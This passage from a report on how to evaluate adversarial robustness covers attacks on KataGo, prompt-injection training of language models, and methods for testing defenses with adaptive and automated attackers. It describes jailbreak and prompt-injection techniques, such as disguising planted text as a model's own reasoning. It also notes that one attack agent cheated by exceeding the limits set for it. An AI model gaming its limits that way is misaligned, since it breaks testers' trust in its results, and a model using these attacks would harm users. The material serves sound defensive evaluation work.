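The board game Go allows a more controlled test. The rules fix what an attacker can do, every game has a clear winner, and researchers can train a new attacker after each repair. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better with more search steps per move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) estimates that KataGo's December 2023 version was superhuman at 64 search steps per move.

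In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo. The program gets KataGo to surround a small group of the program's stones with a ring, then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger, and according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it still predicts a win long after the game is lost. This cyclic attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move and 72% when it used ten million, even though amateurs can beat the attacking program.

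Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses against this attack:

- KataGo's developer had added positions showing the attack to the program's training. At first, 0.08% of training games began from such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent.
- The researchers themselves repeatedly trained an attacker and then repaired the program against it.
- They also trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network builds up its view from local patterns, and its developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudged large rings.

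All three defenses performed well against the original attacker. The December 2023 version of KataGo never lost to it, and the transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 search steps. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers, which could query each defended network but not read its weights.

| Defended program | New attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defended program's |
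|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | Same cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | Same cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Ninth repaired version | Atari (complex cyclic) | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | Stalling (cyclic) | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| | Ninth attacker (cyclic) | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
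| | Ninth attacker (cyclic) | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from. The transformer's figure is high because the transformer itself was trained for only 563 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day of computation on a single V100 chip). Adapting the original attacker to it took 409 GPU-days.

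In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attackers to the program's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 steps had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic attacker's at 4,096 steps from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older cyclic attacker for another 293 GPU-days, and it won 75% of games against the May version. It also won 35% of games against the December version at 65,536 steps, compared with 27% for the attacker trained against that version, so the December version was more vulnerable than its first test had suggested.

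These results also affect how to read a separate test of network design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that mixing transformer layers with the usual kind lowered the original attacker's success from 70.44% to 23.91%, measured on 24 supplied games. That is a large improvement against that attacker, but the pure transformer had looked even safer against it and then lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker, despite using far more search.

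### Nine rounds of attack and repair

In each round of the second defense, Tseng and colleagues first trained the program further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. They then trained the attacker further against the updated program. They stopped when the attacker won most games at a chosen search level or had used up its computing budget.

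After nine rounds, the program lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier attackers, provided it could search enough. The researchers did not repair the program against the ninth attacker, which won 59% of games at 4,096 steps and 42% at 65,536. The earlier results gave no indication of losses that large, but the earlier attackers were not a held-out suite, because the program had trained against them.

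Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers outside the nine rounds, and these come closer to a held-out test. The atari attacker is named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, and the stalling attacker passes on its first few turns. Both beat the ninth version in most games at 512 steps, but at 4,096 steps they won only 4% and 5% of games. A tester who ran only these two would have learned that the program was weak with little search but would have badly underestimated the risk at 4,096 steps.

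An attacker's failure could also be misleading. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly once their opponents searched more, so the matching versions of the program seemed fairly robust. But the ninth attacker later beat every earlier version, even when those versions searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had got stuck refining the first method that worked a little.

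The repairs also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original won 66% of games against the ninth repaired version when both used 4,096 search steps.

### When a variation still wins

Nearly all the new attackers used some form of the cyclic attack, varying the size and location of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These differences barely matter to a human player, because anyone who knows to capture the inner group before the ring is lost can beat them all. KataGo's networks trained on many versions of the attack but still did not learn this general rule.

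The one clear exception was the gift attack. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids that recapture, and the attacker uses the extra move to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. The developer later found that older versions misjudged the same positions, so the defense did not cause the weakness.

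The atari attack is harder to classify. Tseng and colleagues call it a complex cyclic attack in their paper because it ends with the capture of a ring. But the attacker also leaves many of its own stones open to capture and builds the trap around connections between stones that are normally secure. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists it with the gift attack as one of two "qualitatively new" strategies. Both descriptions are reasonable, but a forecast that the next attack will be a variation on the cyclic one would be correct under the first description and wrong under the second.

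The Go results are compatible with those of Dabas and colleagues because most of the new Go attacks reused an old idea, but those attacks still won. A defense can fail against an attack that people would describe as similar to earlier ones, because the model may treat the new inputs very differently. Similarly, the image classifiers that Zimmerli and colleagues trained on geometric masks failed on similar masks in new colors.

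A new attack can also take less compute to train when it resembles an old one. The original cyclic attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train from scratch. The attacker that beat the May 2024 version needed only 293 more GPU-days because its training started from an existing attacker.

### Coverage and cost as real gains

Supporters of broad suites can reply that a defense can be useful without being complete. Training against more attacks stops more of them and makes the remaining ones harder to find. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a plain-language account of the Go work, reports that attacks on the defended programs required more computing than attacks on the undefended one. The ninth attacker's training took 7,337 GPU-days in total, about three times as much as the original attacker's, and its win rate at 4,096 steps was 59%, compared with 97% for the original.

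The gain depends on how much the program searches. Against the ninth repaired version at 256 search steps, the atari attacker won over 60% of games after about 500 GPU-days of training, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 steps, the repaired program was much harder to beat, and the atari attacker's progress stalled.

Tseng and colleagues define this kind of robustness as the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. An experiment can only give an upper limit on this, since a training method that needs less computing may exist. Researchers also cannot easily predict how much more training an attacker will need. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then suddenly found a strategy that worked. The researchers could not tell whether the atari attacker had stalled permanently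 or was about to improve just as suddenly.

Over the nine rounds, the repairs took 282 GPU-days and the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. They suggest finding ways to produce varied attackers with less compute, or training methods that let a program learn more from each attacker.

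OpenAI has tried to do this for language models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. The training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs. They then used the attacker's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red discovered a method that disguises planted text as the target model's own reasoning. The researchers considered it new, but another team discovered it at about the same time, which suggests that attackers tend to arrive at the same ideas. GPT-5.1, which had not been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted only 5.2% of attacks that used this method, while GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. On attacks, datasets and task types held out of its training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Wider coverage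 brought large gains, but they carried over unevenly to the held-out tests.

GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when it attacked GPT-5.6 directly and could revise its attempts after each query. That is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and Wallace and colleagues describe no attacker newly trained against GPT-5.6. In the Go experiments, training an attacker against the final version of the program raised the program's loss rate from a few percent to 42%.

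### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

Both sides can accept these results because they disagree about attacks that don't exist yet. The most useful evidence would therefore be forecasts recorded before those attacks appear. Researchers could freeze a dictionary and a defended model, then publish predictions of how well the dictionary will explain later attacks and how often those attacks will beat the model.

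If the recombination argument justifies relying on suites, attacks that the dictionary explains well should fail much more often than attacks it explains badly. If the two groups succeed about equally often, the dictionary describes attacks but doesn't predict whether the defense will stop them.

A modest number of new attacks could show that a forecast is badly wrong. Suppose the researchers predict that at most 10% of new attacks will break the model, and 8 of the next 20 do. If the attacks are independent, 8 or more would succeed less than 0.05% of the time if the true rate were 10%. But twenty attacks are too few to reliably detect a smaller error. If the true rate were 20%, a standard test at the 5% level would reject the forecast only about 37% of the time.

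The new attacks would have to come from two groups: people who have never seen the defense and people who can study and query it. Piet and colleagues' data resemble attacks from the first group, and Tseng and colleagues' attackers resemble the second. A suite might forecast the first group's success well but the second's badly. Whoever decides whether an attack is a variation should follow rules written in advance and not know which attacks succeeded. Otherwise, they could call the atari attack old or new depending on which label made the forecast look right.

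Researchers could get an answer sooner from Go than from jailbreaks, because in Go they can produce the next attacker themselves. They could repair the Go program against the ninth attacker, then record a forecast of the tenth attacker's win rate at each search level before training the tenth attacker.

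## Designing the evaluation and wording the claim it supports

Developers about to release a model have to judge its robustness before the next attack appears, but they can plan the evaluation so that a later attack would clearly contradict a false claim of robustness. The order of the steps matters because a developer who has seen the results can easily adjust the claim or the defense to fit them.

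### Fixing the claim and the defense

The evaluation begins with a written threat model and a claim. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim as a statement about a system that people can judge true or false and support with objective evidence. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a claim that an image classifier keeps 90% accuracy when an attacker with full white-box access changes images by up to 0.031 in L-infinity distance. Any attack within those limits that lowers accuracy below 90% refutes the claim.

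A developer can make a narrow claim like this one, a broad claim such as robustness to unforeseen attacks, or both, if the report of the results keeps them apart. The narrow claim is testable but may leave out most of what users will face. No finite test can confirm the broad claim, although it covers what users care about. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise anyone who proposes a general image defense to test it against rotations, shifts, common corruptions and random noise as well. A claim is too vague to test if the developer cannot name a result that would make them withdraw it.

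The claim also has to define what counts as a successful attack. When Zhang and colleagues test web agents with a defense that raises alarms, they count an attack as successful only if the harmful action happens before the first alarm. A looser rule would have raised the success rate without any change in the defense. The choice of tasks also affects the success rate. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses against prompt injection. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, their attack got past the PIGuard filter 17.3% of the time when the user had spelled out the whole task, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions were in an outside document.

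The developer then freezes the defense and records the date. The freeze can cover the model alone or the whole system, including its filters, thresholds and query limits. Testing the model alone makes it easier to locate a weakness, but attackers face the whole system. The denoiser that won the 2017 competition looked strong only because nobody had yet attacked the whole system at once. If a defense updates itself, the freeze should cover the update procedure. *CAITLYN* (2026) describes a defense that writes new detection rules as attacks appear and can share attack samples between installations, and it considers an attacker who joins the sharing network and submits fake samples.

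A frozen defense can still be public. Carlini and colleagues ask developers to release the code and the exact model they evaluated, and to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. A developer may keep a small secret, such as fresh random numbers for each input, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. If someone adjusts a threshold after seeing the test results, the defense is no longer frozen, and those results describe only the earlier version.

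### Running the suite first

The held-out suite comes first because it takes little work to run, and a clear failure makes the more demanding steps unnecessary. With a limited budget, a tester can run many kinds of attack briefly, which exposes more kinds of weakness, or run a few for longer, which gives a more reliable result for each. Carlini and colleagues warn that adding nearly identical attacks helps little in either case.

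The tester should also run the suite on the undefended model. When Ma and colleagues ran a standard fixed attack on undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded only 0.3% of the time. A near-zero success rate for that attack after adding a defense is therefore no evidence that the defense works. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a failing attack. For example, random guessing may find errors that the gradient search misses, or the model may still classify some images correctly however large a change the attacker is allowed to make.

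If a developer claims that a model resists every change that preserves a picture's meaning, one attack in the suite that fools the model refutes the claim. If every attack fails, the claim may still be false, because an attack outside the suite could work. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, says this is true of computer security in general, where observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to scientific theories, which, in the philosopher Karl Popper's view, improve when people find counterexamples and revise them.

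A successful attack refutes a robustness claim only if it kept to the threat model and the attacked input still has a clear right answer. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack outside the stated threat model useful research, but not a break of the defense. Testers have to check that the attack's final output stays within the threat model's limits, as the faulty first re-evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" showed.

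The result also depends on how the tester combines the attacks. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it:

per-input accuracy = average over images x of [ min over attacks a of 1{f(a(x)) = y} ]

Here a(x) is the image that attack a produces from x, and the expression in braces equals 1 if the classifier f still gives the correct label y. In the following invented example, three attacks are each run against a classifier on five images.

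| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Safe from all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Yes |
| 2 | Wrong | Right | Right | No |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | No |
| 5 | Right | Wrong | Right | No |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The classifier's average accuracy across the three attacks is 73%, and its accuracy under the most damaging one is 60%. But only one image in five survives all three, a per-input score of 20%, so an attacker who can try each attack in private will succeed on the other four. The per-input score is also harder to inflate. Adding a fourth attack that never worked would raise the average to 80% but leave the per-input score at 20%.

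### Bringing in attackers who know the defense

After a defense passes the suite, people with full knowledge of how it works try to break it. Outsiders are better suited to this than the team that built the defense, because they have no stake in the result. People who have spent months making a defense work tend to believe in it. In their 2020 study of thirteen defenses, Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without considering how to change it for the new one. Outsiders cost more and are slower to start. The designers, who know the system best, can still help by answering their questions.

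Testers should state what the attackers knew and what they could observe. *PIPETTE* (2026) distinguishes "defense-adaptive" attackers, who know the design, from "iterative-adaptive" ones, who revise each attempt after seeing the response to the previous one. A strong test gives the attackers both advantages.

The attackers also need to build a separate attack for each defense being compared. *RATION* (2026), which presents an access-control system for AI agents, tuned attacks against its own defense and then replayed them on rival defenses, and it acknowledges that this may underestimate how vulnerable the rivals are. *APEX* (2026), which also concerns agents, optimized each attack separately against every defense.

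An adaptive attack should do at least as well as a fixed one, because a real attacker could always use the fixed one. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks did worse against some weak defenses because the study's rules required each new attack to differ from all the known ones it started from. Testers can avoid this by combining the adaptive attack's results with the suite's and applying the per-input rule to the combined results.

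When an attack fails, the tester needs to know whether it could have succeeded. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check this by creating adversarial examples that a competent attack should find. The tester keeps the defended network but replaces its last layer with one that chooses between two classes. The new layer is trained to put the original image and others close to it in one class, and a few images at the edge of the perturbation set in the other. Each edge image is then a known adversarial example for the modified network. The tester runs the original attack on this network and measures how often it finds an adversarial example.

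Zimmermann and colleagues checked the attacks used in 13 published evaluations by testing whether they could find planted adversarial examples. An attack failed if it found them for fewer than 95% of pictures, and 11 of the 13 failed. One defense had a reported accuracy of about 60%, but its attack found a planted example for only 4% of pictures. After the researchers corrected an error in the evaluation code and ran the attack for more steps, accuracy was at most 1%. The other two evaluations passed the check but were also faulty, so the check can expose a weak attack but can't prove that an attack is strong enough.

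### Plotting success against effort

A single success rate doesn't show how much effort the attacks took, so the tester should plot success against effort. The main choice is which unit of effort to use. Queries are suitable when the service can limit them, compute when the attacker has a copy of the model, and working hours when the attackers are human.

VentureBeat reports that in tests in coding environments, adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 33.6% of the time with ten. The second figure is close to the 38% expected if each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, so repetition helped the attacker almost as much as it could have with independent attempts. A developer who published only the first figure would have understated the risk from an attacker who tries ten times by a factor of about seven.

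According to a *Conference Report* on a computer-assurance meeting, researchers from Chalmers University tried as early as 1996 to measure a computer system's security by how many hours students took to break into it. These times roughly followed an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. Under that distribution, the chance of a breach within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/4), which is 22% after one hour and 86% after eight.

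Testers should measure the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of using it, because thousands of people can copy an attack that one person found. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), in which an AI agent looks for weaknesses in other agents, counts the queries used for discovery. It then tests what the attacking agent learned on new cases, with one attack per case, no further search and a limit of 600 seconds.

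Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computing, arguing that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. They are right when the claim is that no successful attack exists. A developer who claims only that attacks take a lot of computing needs to show the curve of attack success against computing, and has to say where it ends. If success is still rising when the test ends, the last point mainly reflects when the tester stopped. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of search steps to check that the success rate does not increase. Even a flat curve can mislead, because success can come suddenly, as it did for the first KataGo attacker.

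### Adding later attacks and testing every repair

Attacks published after the freeze date are the closest a tester can get to attacks that the designers could not have foreseen. The tester can run all of them or select some by a rule written in advance, such as every attack with public code from two named conferences. Running them all prevents favoritism but soon becomes a lot of work. A rule reduces the work, but nobody should change it after seeing which attacks succeed. The tester should report these results separately from the original suite's score, because an average over old and new attacks would hide a failure on the new ones.

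The list of attacks will keep growing. Herley points out that new information can show that a set of precautions is insufficient, but no observation can show that one of them is unnecessary. A maintainer therefore has to drop old attacks to save resources, without proof that they no longer matter.

Every repair creates a new defense that needs a new test. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the test data in ordinary machine learning, because it should come after the last change to the defense. Rerunning the old attacks takes little effort and shows whether the repair worked on them, but only a new adaptive attack can show whether attackers can get around the repair.

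*CAITLYN* illustrates the difference. Its designers let an attacker read the detection rules and rewrite 113 attacks that the defense had blocked, although 50 of these contained text that the attacker could not change without ruining the attack. The defense missed 38 of the rewritten attacks. The system then wrote new rules based on those 38, and the designers report that it closed such gaps quickly and with little effect on ordinary use. That is useful evidence about the speed of repair. Another round of attacks would be needed to test whether an attacker who reads the new rules could evade them again, and in Go, attackers often succeeded again after a repair. If a repaired system stops the old attacks but fails against slight variations, it has probably only memorized the old ones.

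### Three scores for one defense

In a hypothetical case, a developer tests a defended image classifier on 1,000 pictures. Its accuracy averages 60% across the attacks in a held-out suite, and is 35% when a picture counts as correct only if every attack on it fails. Outside attackers then study the code and reduce accuracy to 8%, using only changes that the threat model allows.

| Score | A claim it supports | A claim it does not support |
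|---|---|---|
| 60% | Against an attack picked at random from this suite, the model labels 60% of these pictures correctly. | The model will label 60% of pictures correctly under the next new attack. |
| 35% | An attacker who can choose the best attack in the suite for each picture still fails on 35% of them. | At least 35% of the pictures are safe from every attack in the threat model. |
| 8% | Robust accuracy on these pictures, within the threat model, is at most 8%. | The model will keep 8% accuracy whatever the attacker does. |

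All three scores can be correct because they describe different attackers. The 60%, with its confidence limits for randomly drawn attacks, would be a forecast only if the suite were a random sample of future attacks. The difference between 35% and 8% is the share of pictures on which the suite missed a successful attack. If the outside attackers had lowered the score only to 34%, the suite would have predicted their results well, but 34% would still be an upper limit on robustness.

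The headline score depends on the developer's threat model. If the attacker is assumed to have full knowledge, the headline score is 8%. A complete statement might be: "We froze version 2.1 on March 1. Four outside attackers with its code and weights spent 200 hours attacking it and reduced accuracy from 94% to 8% within an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Stronger attacks may reduce accuracy further." A reader can tell from this who attacked the model, under what limits and for how long, and anyone with the released model can check the claim.

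### Where a fixed suite is most useful

A developer with fifty candidate models cannot hire attackers for each of them, but can use a suite to eliminate the weakest at little cost. This works best when the candidates are similar. In a study by He and colleagues, for example, fixed attacks correctly ranked versions of one agent defense. If the candidates work in different ways, it is safer to send several finalists to the adaptive test than to trust small differences between the top scores.

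Suites are also appropriate for hazards that do not adapt to the system being tested, such as fog for a car's vision system. If the test conditions match those on the road in kind and frequency, the average score is a fair estimate of performance. Finding rare failures still requires a deliberate search. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random tests would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

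Some attackers cannot query the defense or observe what it does, so they must rely on methods they already know. A suite built from those methods can estimate their success fairly well, but the developer has to be sure that the attackers have no similar system to practice on. Attacks tuned on one system can work on another, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' tests of web agents.

### The cost of adaptive testing and how far software can do it

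Adaptive testing is expensive mostly because it takes skilled people a long time, and much of that time can go into rebuilding the defense before attacking it. According to Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide, the researchers who examined the ICLR 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. A developer can therefore make testing much less expensive by releasing working code.

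Tramèr and colleagues held in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", a view that Yao and colleagues' program partly answered. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues) tested automation more broadly by asking AI agents to break image defenses using the defenses' code. The benchmark has 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent breaks a defense if it reduces accuracy to less than half its normal level.

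The best agents broke 21% of the real projects and 75% of the course exercises. Running an agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. Half of the 40 failures on real projects happened before any attack began, because the agent could not make the defense's code usable. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a software library. In many of these cases the obstacle was untidy code, which would not stop a patient attacker.

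The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that by July 2025 an ensemble of agents had broken 37% of the real projects and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real projects. AI models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

Agents can also invent better general-purpose attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents more than 30 published methods for attacking language models and let them write and test new ones. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the best new method succeeded on up to 80% of held-out requests, compared with less than 50% for the published methods. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, a new method succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the published methods. The agents had developed this method on unrelated models,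 so it counts as a static attack that a tester could add to a fixed suite. The agents mostly recombined known ideas. One began to cheat by exceeding the limits set for the attack, which improved its score in development but not on the held-out cases. Testers therefore need to check that automated attackers stay within their limits, just as they do with human attackers.

The *AutoDojo* benchmark shows that an automated adaptive test can be small. For each target, a language model revises the attack text six times, with only each version's success rate as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it reached only 4.6%, whereas the much larger search by Nasr and colleagues usually beat PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and rules differ, but a small search that fails is weak evidence of robustness.

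Some defenses in Ma and colleagues' test held up, mainly those that restrict what an agent may do instead of trying to recognize malicious text. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models tested. Nasr and colleagues left this kind of defense out of their study, so whether it would withstand skilled human attackers is still unknown.

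Software now carries out many adaptive attacks from start to finish, so the 2020 claim by Tramèr and colleagues that such attacks cannot be automated no longer holds as a general rule. Software still cannot replace people entirely. Nasr and colleagues noted in late 2025 that experts routinely broke leading models and defenses on which automated attacks had failed. Because one working attack refutes a claim of robustness, it makes sense to run the automated attackers right after the suite and reserve the experts for defenses that survive both.
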